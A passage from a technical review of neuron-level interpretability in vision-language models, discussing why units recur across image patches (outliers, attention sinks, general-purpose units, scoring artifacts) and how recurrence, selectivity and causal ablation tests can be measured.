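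The outliers had lost information about their own location but were often more useful than ordinary patches for identifying the main subject. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network detects patches that add little and reuses them to store and process information about the whole image. They tested this by adding "registers", extra positions that have learned starting values and don't correspond to any part of the image. The outliers disappeared from the patches in models trained with registers.

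An outlier patch vector can make a unit recur in a region that doesn't contain what the unit detects. For example, a unit that detects aircraft might be active on a plane's wings and fuselage, and also on one patch of empty sky, which would appear in a heatmap as an isolated bright square. Even though the unit's label is right, it would be wrong to claim that the unit explains something in that piece of sky. Measuring the length of each patch vector would help identify such cases.

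This pattern is common but not universal. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the tests on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 and found outliers in small models, including one version of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with text. Two other small models had none. In PVT, a network that shrinks its grid from stage to stage, outliers predicted the image's class less accurately than ordinary patches did (63.5% against 69.3%). Some patches in one version of DINOv2 drew a great deal of attention without having long vectors, so a bright spot in an attention map does not prove that a patch is an outlier.

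None of these tests included BEIT. It may have fewer outliers, because *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, discussed below, found none of the usual kind in MAE, another encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. But MAE reconstructs pixels, while BEIT reconstructs codes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a captioning system, the outliers matter only if they still have an effect inside the language model. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that they do in LLaVA-1.5. Each image typically had three to five patches with very long vectors. While the language model wrote its answer, each of these patches received an average of 1.13% of its attention, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary patch.

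Luo and colleagues then blocked attention to the image patches, so that no patch could draw on another, and decoded each patch vector into words. In 300 pictures of cats, the outliers were strongly associated with "cat", and ordinary patches much less so. Pictures of people gave a similar result. The model also answered questions using either the outliers alone or everything except them. The outliers alone worked well for questions about the whole of a simple image, but removing them improved its answers about local details. A unit for cats in LLaVA could therefore be active at several patches that do not show a cat, and its activity there could affect the answer.

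### Patches that are nearly the same in every image

Language models also produce outliers, which contain very little information about the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few enormous numbers that appear at a few positions in the residual stream, often including the first. "Activation" here means one entry of the residual stream, not the value of a hidden unit. When the researchers set these numbers to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. When they replaced the numbers with their averages over other texts, accuracy stayed at 68.9%, so the model needs these numbers but depends little on their exact values.

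The same study found similar constants in the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, which complicates the idea that registers store useful information about the image. In versions of DINOv2 with registers, replacing every register's contents at every layer with an average over 10,000 images changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Linear models can extract information about the image from outliers and registers, but the network doesn't seem to need the information in its registers to classify the image.

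These constants can make the same units active in every image. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the enormous numbers in language models to a small number of early MLPs. After normalization, the vectors at the affected positions are almost identical, whatever the input. A later unit that is active at one of these positions should therefore be active at all of them, across images. The units in the study's models use a different non-linear function from GPT-J's, so the large numbers may first arise differently in GPT-J.

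Image patches can become outliers of this type inside a language model. Researchers call them visual attention sinks because they attract a lot of attention whatever the question is. According to *See What You Are Told* (2025), these patches have large values in the same dimensions as the sinks that form in text. Visual sinks usually lie in the background, but so do most patches. In one comparison, 90.5% of sinks and 82.9% of all patches were in the background. In another, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

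*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the sinks' vectors already have a similarity above 0.95 across images when they enter the language model. It also reports that the language model makes little use of the image encoder's outliers, which contradicts what Luo and colleagues found in LLaVA.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison, covering ten vision-language models. A patch counted as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention to the image. In seven models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of that attention. Their share seems to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. Two of the models had the same encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention in one and 24% in the other.

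Zhang and colleagues found that a patch becomes a sink when its key, the vector that determines how much attention it attracts, points in the same direction as the key of the model's text sink. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. In four of the models, they removed the component in that direction from the patch sinks' keys. The attention mostly returned to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Sinks in these models can therefore dominate an attention map while contributing almost nothing to the answer.

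Three versions of Gemma 4 behaved differently. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby positions, so the text sink is often out of range. Image patches act as sinks instead, and the models do use their content.

GPT-J could be in a similar position, because the image patches come first in its prompt and there is no earlier text to act as a sink. None of the 140 rows is at the first patch, but there could still be a sink there. Because of normalization, what a unit adds to a very long vector has little effect on later layers, so the unit's score is low.

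The lists contain one hint that the same units tend to recur together at certain patches. Units 15864 and 4819 in layer 10, neither of which has a clear meaning, appear together at patch 182 in one image and at both patch 146 and patch 160 in another. Schwettmann and colleagues do not report the lengths of the patch vectors, which would help show whether these patches are outliers.

### Units with several meanings or none

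A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, so it may recur because an image contains more than one of them. If a unit responds to both horses and brickwork, it could rank highly for a horse and for the stable wall behind it. A label based on the horse would then be wrong for the wall. A researcher can detect this by collecting many regions that activate the unit and checking whether they fall into unrelated groups.

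A broad feature can easily look like several unrelated ones. The watermark filter described earlier, for example, responded to thin light strokes in pictures of very different things.

GPT-J has a similar case. Unit 11916 in layer 6 favors "herd", "racing" and "horses", but it ranks fifth for an image whose top units mostly favor words about cars. It is also among the top units for another image, alongside the unit that Schwettmann and colleagues present as a horse detector. Unit 11916 could be polysemantic, responding separately to horses and to cars. But unit 3273 in layer 7, which favors "ride" and "riders", also ranks highly for both images, so both units may respond to things that people ride. The favored words don't show what activates the units, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

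A general-purpose unit has a role in processing almost any image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) identified such units while looking for the source of outlier patches. In a version of OpenCLIP, they found that the outliers first appeared after one MLP. They compared each unit's average activation at outliers with its average at ordinary patches over 1,000 images. Fewer than ten units in that MLP were consistently very active at the outliers, and the ones they mapped were active at every outlier in an image and almost nowhere else.

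Jiang and colleagues called these "register neurons" and showed that the units control where the outliers form. They selected ten such units, copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared at the chosen patch. Doing the same with random units had little effect. They could also move the outliers to an extra blank position outside the image without reducing the model's accuracy on ImageNet. But when they set the units to zero without moving the outliers, accuracy fell by about 20%.

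Register neurons help the network process an image, whatever it shows, so labelling them with a concept can be misleading. Since removing them harms classification in general, an attribution method could reasonably give them high scores for "horse", "airliner" and many other classes. They would recur at each outlier within an image, and across images. A researcher who examined a single photograph might wrongly conclude that they explain the horse, or the patch of grass where they happened to be active.

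Unit 15864 in GPT-J may be general-purpose in this sense, although a high rank for five images is much weaker evidence than Jiang and colleagues have for their units. Schwettmann and colleagues based their claim that their method avoids such units on an experiment that included only units that passed the readability filter. Units 15864, 4819, and 927 in layer 10 have too few dictionary words among their strongest tokens to pass, so the experiment excluded three of the four units that recur most widely in the published lists.

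### One target for every region

Recurrence can also result from the scoring method. The GPT-J study scores every patch against the same word, the caption's first noun. If an image shows a horse and a fence and the caption is "a horse in a field", the top units at the fence are those that contributed most to "horse" from the fence's patches, and even a unit that detects fences perfectly may not be among them.

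Suppose one unit detects horses and another detects fences, and each unit's effect on a word's logit is the same from either of two image patches. A unit's score is its value multiplied by that effect.

| | Horse unit | Fence unit |
|---|---|---|
| Value at a horse patch | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Value at a fence patch | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Effect on "horse" per unit of value | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Score for "horse" at the horse patch | 1.0 | 0.002 |
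| Score for "horse" at the fence patch | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The horse unit ranks first in both places, even though the fence unit is six times as active at the fence. If the target were "fence" and the two units' effects were swapped, the scores at the fence patch would be 0.01 for the horse unit and 1.5 for the fence unit.

The real score works the same way. It depends on the target only through the gradient of the noun's logit with respect to the MLP's output at each patch. If that gradient points in a similar direction at two patches, the score favors the same units in that layer at both, whatever the patches contain, and only a large difference in activation can overcome this. The procedure itself therefore causes some of the recurrence within an image, and ranking units separately for each region would have the same problem.

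A researcher can check for this effect by changing the target. The gradient exists for every token in the vocabulary, including words the model did not choose, so the fence's patches can be scored against "fence" with one more backward pass. If a unit drops off the list when the target changes, it ranked highly at the fence because of its connection with "horse". A unit that ranks highly at the fence for both words may be general-purpose. The original list shows which units contributed to "horse" from a given region, but not which units explain what the region contains.

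The baseline can favor certain units too. Gradient times activation compares a unit with zero, so a unit with the same large value in every image can score highly each time, even though it carries no information about what any image shows. The experiment on LLaMA2-7B illustrates the difference, since setting the constants to zero was disastrous and setting them to their averages had almost no effect. To measure how much a unit's response to this particular image mattered, a researcher could subtract its average value $\bar Z^k$ over many images:

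$$\left(Z_p^k - \bar Z^k\right)\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

A constant unit would then score zero. But this version would also give a low score to a unit that contributes equally to every image's caption, so it measures something different from the original score.

### Recurrence in a good detector

One reply to these concerns is that a unit that detects a concept should recur across regions. A unit that detects horses, for example, should be active over a horse's whole body and in every picture of a horse.

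Some researchers make recurrence a requirement. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified the 352,256 MLP units of LLaVA-1.5 by whether they respond to images, text or both. For each unit, they examined the 50 samples that activated it most, out of 23,000 images with descriptions. They counted the unit as responding to an image only if more than four patches were strongly active. One unit they show was active on the doughnut patches of a photograph and on the word "doughnuts" in the text. This pattern is good evidence of a consistent response, and it depends on the unit recurring.

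The reply is sound, but it covers only some of the causes:

| Cause of recurrence | Is it what we would expect from a good detector? |
|---|---|
| An object covers several patches | Yes |
| The unit responds to the whole scene | Yes for the scene, but not for an object in it |
| Attention copies information between patches | Partly, since the unit responds to the concept but in the wrong place |
| Outlier patches hold image-wide information | Partly, for the same reason |
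| Outlier patches are nearly the same in every image | No |
| The unit is polysemantic | Only in regions that contain the concept |
| The unit is general-purpose | No |
| All regions share a target or a zero baseline | No, since the score can repeat a unit that does not detect what is in the region |

The reply also implies that a detector should not appear for images that lack its concept. This seems plausible for the exercise unit that appears for two of the GPT-J images, since both lists contain other units connected with sport. It is much harder to argue for unit 15864, which appears for five images whose top units favor words about topics as different as football, food and rivers. To be a detector, it would have to respond to something that all five images contain and the other two lack.

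## Measuring recurrence and separating specific from general-purpose units

Unit 15864 appears in five of the seven published GPT-J lists, but seven short lists are too few to show that it is general-purpose. To decide such cases, researchers need to compare how often a unit recurs with how often they would expect a unit specific to one concept to recur.

Let $T_k(x,p)$ be the $k$ highest-scoring units at patch $p$ of image $x$, and $T_k(x)$ the $k$ highest-scoring units for the whole image. Two simple counts are

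$$R_u(x) = \sum_p \,[u \in T_k(x,p)] \qquad\qquad F_u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_x \,[u \in T_k(x)]$$

where the brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is the number of images. $R_u$ is the number of patches where unit $u$ ranks highly, and $F_u$ is the share of images for which it does.

A single list of unit-patch pairs gives a poor estimate of $R_u$. Nearly all of an image's pairs can be at one patch, as in some of the GPT-J lists, and then few units can appear at more than one patch. Taking the top $k$ units at each patch separately avoids this problem, but it gives patches that barely affect the caption the same weight as patches that affect it strongly.

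Researchers can also compare whole lists. The overlap of two top-$k$ sets $A$ and $B$ is $|A \cap B|/k$. Some studies use intersection over union instead, which gives lower numbers. If two lists of 100 share 50 units, the first measure gives 0.50 and the second gives $50/150 = 0.33$.

### Why chance is a weak baseline

If two sets of $k$ units come at random from a model with $U$ units, the expected number they share is

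$$\frac{k^2}{U} = \frac{100^2}{458{,}752} \approx 0.02$$

for lists of 100 units in GPT-J. About 98% of random pairs would share nothing, so two lists that share only two units already exceed chance by a factor of about 90. Drawing both sets from layers 5 to 10, where most of the top units are, raises the expected number only to 0.10.

Beating this baseline means little, as the lists that Schwettmann and colleagues published show. With repeats within each image removed, each list contains 14 to 20 units, and two random sets of that size would share about 0.0006 units on average. The 21 pairs of images share an average of one unit, about 1,600 times as many. But unit 15864 accounts for 10 of the 21 matches, and three other units with no clear meaning account for nine more. Only two matches come from units that favor recognizable words, one for exercise and one for tennis.

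A more informative comparison is between images of the same concept and images of different concepts. Three of the seven images have top units connected with sport, which allows a rough version of it:

| Pairs of images | Shared units per pair | Shared units per pair without the four unclear units |
|---|---|---|
| Both connected with sport (3 pairs) | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| All other pairs (18 pairs) | 0.78 | 0 |

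Pairs of sport images share more units than other pairs do, but most of those units also recur elsewhere. The last column is partly circular, because the four units stood out by recurring across topics. A proper test would identify the general-purpose units on one set of images and measure overlap on another.

The same idea works for single units. If $F_u(c)$ is the share of images of concept $c$ for which unit $u$ ranks highly, then

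$$L_u(c) = \frac{F_u(c)}{F_u}$$

measures how much more often it does so for that concept than for images in general. A unit that ranks highly for 80% of horse pictures and 4% of all pictures has a ratio of 20. A unit that ranks highly for 95% of horse pictures and 90% of all pictures has a ratio of about 1.06. Sorting by frequency among horse pictures would put the second unit first, although it says almost nothing about horses. The ratio has its own weakness, since a unit that appears once in a thousand images can get a very high value by accident.

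### Invariance and specificity scores

Pan and colleagues measure recurrence in two ways. The first comes from their shuffling test. If $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the top $k$ units for a word before and after shuffling the patch vectors, the score is

$$r_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{|S_k|}$$

Pan and colleagues called this measure position invariance in the first version of their study and region invariance in the published one. It shows whether the list of highly ranked units stays the same when the patches are reordered, not whether a unit ranks highly in several regions of an image, as the second name might suggest.

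They report higher position invariance for direct contribution than for the GPT-J method (gradient times activation) in LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. In their LLaVA examples, which cover five images and 24 words, 88 of the 96 units in the top-four lists remain after shuffling. The clearest exception is "doorway", which keeps only one of its four units.

Several features of the test make a high score likely. The image encoder has already processed the patches in their normal order, so each vector still carries information about its surroundings. The captions often stay nearly the same, and Pan and colleagues include only words that appear in both captions, which leaves out the cases where shuffling changed the caption most. Direct contribution also scores units at the end of the text, where the model is about to produce the same word. The GPT-J method instead uses scores at the patches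 themselves, and these scores can change when a patch moves.

The second measure, cross-image invariance, takes $N$ different images that contain the same concept and finds the share of units that appear in all $N$ lists:

$$s_{\text{CII}} = \frac{|S_k^1 \cap S_k^2 \cap \dots \cap S_k^N|}{k}$$

With five images per concept and lists of 100 units, Pan and colleagues report these results for 12 common nouns, such as "cat", "beach" and "window":

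| Model | Gradient times activation | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Mainly under 10% | Over 20% |
| InstructBLIP | Under 30% | Mostly over 40% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Mainly under 20% | Mostly over 40% |

This measure is strict because missing one list is enough to exclude a unit. If a cat unit ranks in the top 100 for 80% of cat pictures, and the pictures are independent, it has only a 33% chance of appearing in all five lists. So the score can be low even when many units are fairly consistent.

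The comparison is also biased toward direct contribution. One factor in that score, the match between the unit's output weights and the word, is the same in every image. Suppose the match with "cat" is 5 for one unit and 0.5 for another. The second unit would have to be ten times as active to score as high, so the first has an advantage in every cat picture. The GPT-J method has no such fixed factor because the gradient varies from image to image. Some of the recurrence under direct contribution may occur only because the model is about to write the same word.

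Both measures increase when the same units recur, so a method that returned the same 100 units for every image would score 100% on both, even if those units were useless for distinguishing a cat from a beach. Pan and colleagues do not report the overlap between images of different concepts, which would reveal this failure.

Their examples include both kinds of recurrence. In LLaVA, unit 11440 in layer 28 recurs with a concept. It favors the fragments "flow" and "blo", which could begin "flower" and "bloom", and it is the top unit for "flowers" in three different images: a plant in a greenhouse, a tree in a field and a book cover. Unit 212 in layer 39 is probably general-purpose. It favors an empty string, the digit 1 and punctuation, and it is among the top four units for "dirt" and "fence" in one image, "fists" in another and "toy" in a third. It is also the most active unit at the end of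 the text for a picture of a church.

Three of the top four units for "fence", including unit 212, are also in the top four for "fists", although the words come from unrelated pictures. This is probably because Pan and colleagues score only the first token of a noun, and both words may begin with a token for "f". Anyone comparing lists for different concepts should therefore check that the target tokens differ, because any overlap may otherwise come from spelling.

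Pan and colleagues also propose a specificity score. They take the top unit from each of $n$ images, choose $m$ tokens as concepts for each unit, and average the unit's contributions to them:

$$S@m = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{u}\sum_{t} s_{u,t}$$

They calculate it once with "related" concepts, which are the tokens the unit favors most, and once with random tokens. A large gap between the two results is meant to show that the unit is specific.

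| Number of concepts $m$ | LLaVA, related | LLaVA, random | InstructBLIP, related | InstructBLIP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.549 | 0.018 | 2.504 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 2.333 | 0.014 | 1.774 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.467 | 0.003 | 0.355 | 0.002 |

The gap is large but almost guaranteed, because the related concepts are by definition those that best match the unit's output weights, and for a given activation, the unit's contributions to different tokens can differ only through those weights. The score is lower for a unit that pushes equally towards many words, but not for one that is active in every image. Even unit 212 might score well, since its related concepts would be punctuation and the digit 1. Pan and colleagues give no specificity scores for the GPT-J method, so we can't use this measure to tell which method finds more specific units.

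The drop in the average from 10 to 50 concepts also looks like an artifact. Multiplying each average by the number of concepts gives a total of 23.3 for LLaVA at $m = 10$ and 23.4 at $m = 50$, and the InstructBLIP totals match just as closely. It seems that only ten concepts contributed to the sum at $m = 50$, which was then divided by 50.

A more useful check compares words within one image. Pan and colleagues did this for LLaVA's description of a hotel lobby. They took the top unit for each of eight words, including "desk", "mural" and "plant", and scored it for all eight. On a scale with a highest score of 1, each unit scored between 0.14 and 1.00 for its own word and at most 0.03 for any other. But in a picture of a man at a computer, the top unit for "lap" scored 0.25 for "lap" and 0.17 for "computer", perhaps because of the word "laptop". This test can reveal units that contribute to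 everything in a caption, though it still depends heavily on output weights.

### The GPT-J selectivity test

Schwettmann and colleagues compared activations across concepts directly. They were concerned that their method might merely find units that are highly active for most images, so they ran the following test:

1. They chose 10 varied ImageNet classes and 200 random training images from each.
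2. For each image, they found the 100 units with the highest attribution scores and kept those that passed the readability filter.
3. For each class, they selected the 20 units that appeared for the most images.
4. They measured the average activation of those 20 units, over all patches, on validation images from each of the 10 classes.
5. They divided each average by the highest average the same group reached on any class.

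Each group was most active on its own class, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the procedure finds units tied to image content.

The test rules out the simplest version of the concern, that the method returns the same 20 units for every class. If it did, all ten groups would peak on the same class. The test also uses different images to select the units and to measure them, so the result can't come from peculiarities of the training images.

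A chart of each group's average activation on each class cannot rule out a mixture of specific and general-purpose units. Suppose 15 of the 20 units in a group have an activation of 1 on every class, and the other five have an activation of 2 on their own class and 0 elsewhere. The group's average is 1.25 on its own class and 0.75 on the others. The chart would show a clear peak, with the other classes at 60% of it, although three quarters of the units are unselective. Plotting each unit separately would reveal the unselective units, as would counting how many units the ten groups have in common.

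The readability filter also limits the conclusion, because it excluded most of the widely recurring units. A unit that favors punctuation, for example, could be active in every image without affecting the result. The test therefore supports a claim about readable units, but not about the full ranking. The same method could be used to repeat the test without the filter.

Ten varied classes are also fairly easy to tell apart. A unit that responds to fur could look selective if only one class contained a furry animal. Closely related classes, such as horses, cows and deer, would make a harder test. Averaging over all patches removes location, so a unit could be selective for pictures of horses because it responds to the fields in them.

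### Filtering by agreement across prompts

Instead of measuring recurrence after making a list, some methods use it to decide which units belong on the list. An influential example comes from text-only models. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for units that help the language model BERT recall a fact, such as the capital of a country. Their filter has four steps:

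1. Write several prompts that express the same fact in different ways.
2. For each prompt, score every MLP unit by integrated gradients, with the correct answer as the target.
3. Keep the units whose scores exceed a threshold for that prompt.
4. Keep only the units that remain for more than a chosen share of the prompts.

The filter should remove units that respond to one particular phrase and keep those involved in recalling the fact. A corresponding filter for images would keep the units that recur across several photographs of horses with different backgrounds.

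But a general-purpose unit also recurs, so this step tends to keep it. Removing it requires a second comparison, with prompts about other facts or pictures of other objects. The filter can also discard useful units. If one unit detects a horse's head and another detects its legs, each may miss the top list in photographs that show only part of the animal, even though the model depends on both. Two units with overlapping roles might also alternate in the top list, so that both fall below the required share.

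### Filtering by removing the object

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compare each photograph with a copy from which the object is missing. They studied MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model built on Llama 2, and proceeded as follows:

1. They removed an object, such as a bear, by filling in its area from the surrounding pixels, a technique known as inpainting.
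2. They subtracted each unit's activations for the edited image from those for the original, and kept a unit if the difference exceeded a threshold at any image position.
3. They calculated gradient times activation for the object's name in the original image, and kept the remaining units that exceeded a second threshold.

The first stage should remove units that are equally active with and without the bear, including many general-purpose units. The second should remove units that respond to the bear but do not contribute to the word.

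To test the result, Sato and Takagi used 90 photographs covering 30 kinds of object. They added random noise to the selected units at the image positions and generated new captions. Suppression is the share of captions that no longer mentioned the target object. Retention is the share of captions for pictures of other objects that still mentioned those objects. Each method supplied the same number of units.

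| Units chosen by | Suppression | Retention | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.560 |
| Direct contribution | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.554 |
| Two-stage filtering | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.734 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect from a list containing many general-purpose units, because disturbing them removes the target word but also damages captions for other images. With the strongest noise, disturbing the gradient units for "bear" removed the word from 92% of captions, but none of the captions for other objects still named the correct object. At a lower noise level, one caption turned into a long string of the letter R. Two-stage filtering removed "bear" from 79% of captions with the strongest noise, with a retention of 0.61.

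The second row is less informative because Sato and Takagi averaged direct contribution over the image positions, while Pan and colleagues designed the measure for the end of the text. The chosen units were concentrated in the final layer, whose output at the image positions can't reach the caption. Much of the noise therefore couldn't affect the caption, so the low suppression and high retention are unsurprising.

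Unit 7122 in layer 21, which two-stage filtering selected for "bicycle", is also among the top units that Pan and colleagues list for "motorcycle" in mPLUG-Owl2, another system that uses the same size of Llama 2. In both systems it favors "bi", "cy" and "cycle". Agreement across two systems and two scores is better evidence of a stable role than recurrence under one score, though the role could concern the spelling of the words as much as the vehicles.

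Two-stage filtering can wrongly discard a horse unit if the saddle and stable that remain after the horse is edited out keep the unit active. It also misses units that become less active when the object is present, and its gradient stage can miss units with overlapping roles. A fixed activation threshold is biased against layers with small activations.

The method works only if the original caption names the object, the edited caption does not, and the inpainting removes nothing else of interest. Sato and Takagi also set both thresholds by hand for each case. In their examples, the activation threshold ranges from 0.8 to 2.5 and the gradient threshold from 0 to 0.002. A count of how often a unit passes these thresholds would partly reflect how they were set, so such counts would be hard to compare across images.

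### Filtering by domain, type of input or task

A unit's activity can also be compared across broad kinds of material. *MMNeuron* (2024) does this for domains such as medical images, documents and driving scenes. For each unit, it finds the share of tokens in domain $d$ on which the unit is active, $p_d$. It then rescales the shares to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy:

$$q_d = \frac{p_d}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_d q_d \log q_d$$

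With five domains, a unit active in only one has an entropy of 0, and a unit equally active in all five has an entropy of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. The method treats the units with the lowest entropy as domain-specific.

This measure penalizes recurrence across domains but not within one. A unit that is active for every medical image would count as specific, whatever the image shows. A unit that detects printed text would get a high entropy because documents, road signs and labeled scans all contain text, even though its role may be very precise. The measure also ignores how active a unit is, so one that is strongly active for tumors and barely above zero everywhere else could look entirely general. A rarely active unit could look specific, since a few activations in one domain are enough to give an entropy of 0.

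Xu and colleagues classify the units of LLaVA-1.5 by how they respond to images and text. Under the image rule described earlier, "strongly active" means an activation above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The matching rule for text requires an activation above 3 at more than two tokens. They then label each of a unit's 50 top samples as visual, textual, multimodal (both) or unknown (neither), and describe the unit by the share of each type. For example, a unit with 30 visual samples, 15 multimodal ones and 5 unknown ones has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it is mainly visual.

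These categories separate units by type of input, not by concept, so a unit that responds to every image patch and one that responds only to doughnuts can both count as visual. The minimum counts can exclude precise detectors, such as a unit that responds to a wristwatch covering three patches or to a single short word in the text. They may also exclude some general-purpose units by accident, since a unit active only at LLaVA-1.5's few outlier patches would often fail the visual rule.

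Units can also be compared across tasks, as in HONES, a 2026 method that looks for units several tasks share. A unit that both captioning and question answering depend on may detect horses, which matter to both tasks, or it may help the model write grammatical text. Discarding every shared unit would lose the horse detector, and keeping only shared units would lose any unit that matters for a single task, such as counting. To distinguish the two kinds of shared unit, a researcher would have to vary the image within each task and check whether the unit's contribution depends on a horse being present.

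## Testing whether a unit explains a concept

Recurrence counts and selectivity measures describe when a unit ranks highly or is active, so a unit can recur as a horse detector would and still have no effect on whether the model outputs the word "horse". The first section breaks down the claim that a unit explains a concept, and we can test that claim in four parts.

| Part of the claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
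|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to the concept | Edit the concept out of the image and leave the rest alone | The unit's activation stays the same |
| It responds to little else | Measure its activation on many images without the concept, including similar ones | It is active on many of them |
| It affects the output through the concept | In the original image, give the unit the activations it has in the edited one | The word is as probable as before |
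| It does so from the named region | Change the unit only at that region's patches, then only at the others | The patches outside the region matter more |

Ordinary ablation is not quite enough for the effect on the output. Let $x$ be a photograph of a horse, $x'$ a copy with the horse edited out, and $y(x,a)$ the logit of "horse" for image $x$ when the unit has activations $a$ at the patches. The horse's total effect on the logit, and the part that passes through the unit, are

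$$\text{total} = y(x, a_x) - y(x', a_{x'}) \qquad\qquad \text{through the unit} = y(x, a_x) - y(x, a_{x'})$$

Suppose the logit is 8 with the horse and 3 without it. If replacing the unit's activations with those from the edited copy lowers the logit to 7.5, the unit accounts for 0.5 of the total effect of 5, or 10%. A general-purpose unit might be equally active in both versions. Setting it to zero might lower the logit by 2, four times as much, but replacing its activations with those from the edited copy would change nothing. Ablation to zero would therefore rank the general-purpose unit first, although it carries no information about the horse.

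### The GPT-J ablations

The main causal evidence in the running example comes from ablation. For each image in the COCO validation set, Schwettmann and colleagues ranked GPT-J's units by their attribution scores for the caption's first noun. They then removed more and more units from the top of the list and measured the noun's probability. Removing 6,400 units, 1.4% of the total, lowered that probability by 80% on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers had little effect.

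One sample image has the caption "a dog with a cat". Its captions changed as follows:

| Units removed | Top units, full list | Top readable units only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | a dog and a cat | a dog and a cat |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a dog and cat |
| 200 | a dog and a cat | a dog and a cat |
| 400 | a lion and a lioness | a dog and a cat |
| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a lion and a zebra |
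| 3,200 | a tiger | a tiger and a tiger |
| 6,400 | a tiger | a tiger in the jungle |

When the researchers removed 6,400 random units, only one caption across the eight sample images changed its wording, from "the facade of the cathedral" to "the facade".

The dog series is good evidence that the top units carry information about the picture. Without them, the model still described animals but got the species wrong. Other series look more like general damage to the model than the loss of one concept. The caption for a picture of a cake with a message on it became "a man who is a fan of football" after 3,200 units were removed and "the day" after 6,400.

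These results support a claim about a set of units, but they don't show that any particular unit in the set matters. If the 80% fall were divided evenly among 6,400 units, each would account for about 0.01%, but a few hundred units could equally have caused nearly all of it.

The attribution scores predict that individual units have small effects. The highest score in the seven published lists is 0.0214, for a unit at one patch. Since the score estimates a change in the noun's logit, removing that unit at that patch should lower the noun's probability by about 2% at most. The scores for all 20 pairs in the same list add up to 0.15, so removing them all would lower the probability by at most 14%. These are linear estimates and could be far off, particularly if the units overlap. But they give little reason to expect that removing one unit would visibly change the caption.

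The dog series also shows why a unit's role can be hard to establish by removing units in sets. Removing the top 100 units turned the dog into a lion, and removing the next 100 as well brought the dog back. If the ranking worked as intended, those next 100 units had positive scores for "dog", yet removing them after the top 100 favored the dog. A unit's effect can therefore depend on which other units are still working.

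To test unit $u$, a researcher could remove it alone and also measure what it adds to the removal of a larger set $S$. If $\Delta(S)$ is the fall in the target after removing $S$, the second quantity is

$$\Delta(S) - \Delta(S \setminus \{u\})$$

where $S \setminus \{u\}$ is the same set without the unit. In the earlier example of two units feeding a capped output, removing the second unit alone costs 0.1, but removing it after the first costs 0.8. Reporting both numbers would show that the unit matters and that another unit can partly replace it.

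### Better controls than random units

One reason random units are a weak control is that many of them may be barely active for the image, so removing them would change little whatever their role. The score used to pick the top units favors active ones, because it multiplies each unit's value by its effect.

The other reason is that the top units may be general-purpose, like the register neurons described earlier. If the list for "horse" included such units, removing the listed units would lower the probability of "horse" far more than removing random units would, and it would do the same for "airliner". Sato and Takagi's noise experiment produced this kind of general damage in MiniGPT-4.

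A stronger control uses the top units for another concept in the same image. Suppose a photograph shows a horse beside a fence, and a researcher removes equally large sets of units for each word. The invented numbers below are falls in the logarithm of each word's probability:

| Units removed | Fall for "horse" | Fall for "fence" |
|---|---|---|
| Top units for "horse" | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Top units for "fence" | 2.1 | 2.9 |
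| Random units | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removing the horse units lowers "horse" by 2.9 more than removing random units does, but by only 0.9 more than removing the fence units does. Removing any set of units that matter to this image would therefore produce most of the effect on "horse". The case that each set is specific to its concept would be much stronger if removing the horse units lowered only "horse" and removing the fence units lowered only "fence".

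The researcher would need to keep the beginning of the caption fixed and measure each word's probability at its usual position. Otherwise, a change in one word can alter all the words after it. In the dog series, "cat" disappeared too, although the units had been ranked only for "dog". The two words may depend on the same units, or the model may have continued differently after writing "a tiger".

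The choice of the second concept also matters. Dogs and cats both have fur and four legs, so a unit that detects fur could legitimately support both words. A fence is therefore a better choice for testing whether the dog units are general-purpose, while a cat is better for testing whether they are specific to dogs.

### Removing a unit from one region

None of the GPT-J ablations tests the claim about location, because Schwettmann and colleagues removed whole units, not unit-patch pairs.

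To test a region, a researcher could switch the unit off only at the region's patches and compare the result with three other runs:

- the unit is off at an equal number of patches outside the region
- the unit is off at every patch outside the region
- the unit is off everywhere.

If a water unit acts from the lake, switching it off there should have nearly the same effect as switching it off everywhere, and switching it off only outside the lake should have very little effect. If switching it off in either area has a large effect, the unit acts from several places, and naming the lake alone would be misleading. If neither has much effect but switching the unit off everywhere does, that would suggest that the patches inside the lake and those outside it can each supply the information without the other.

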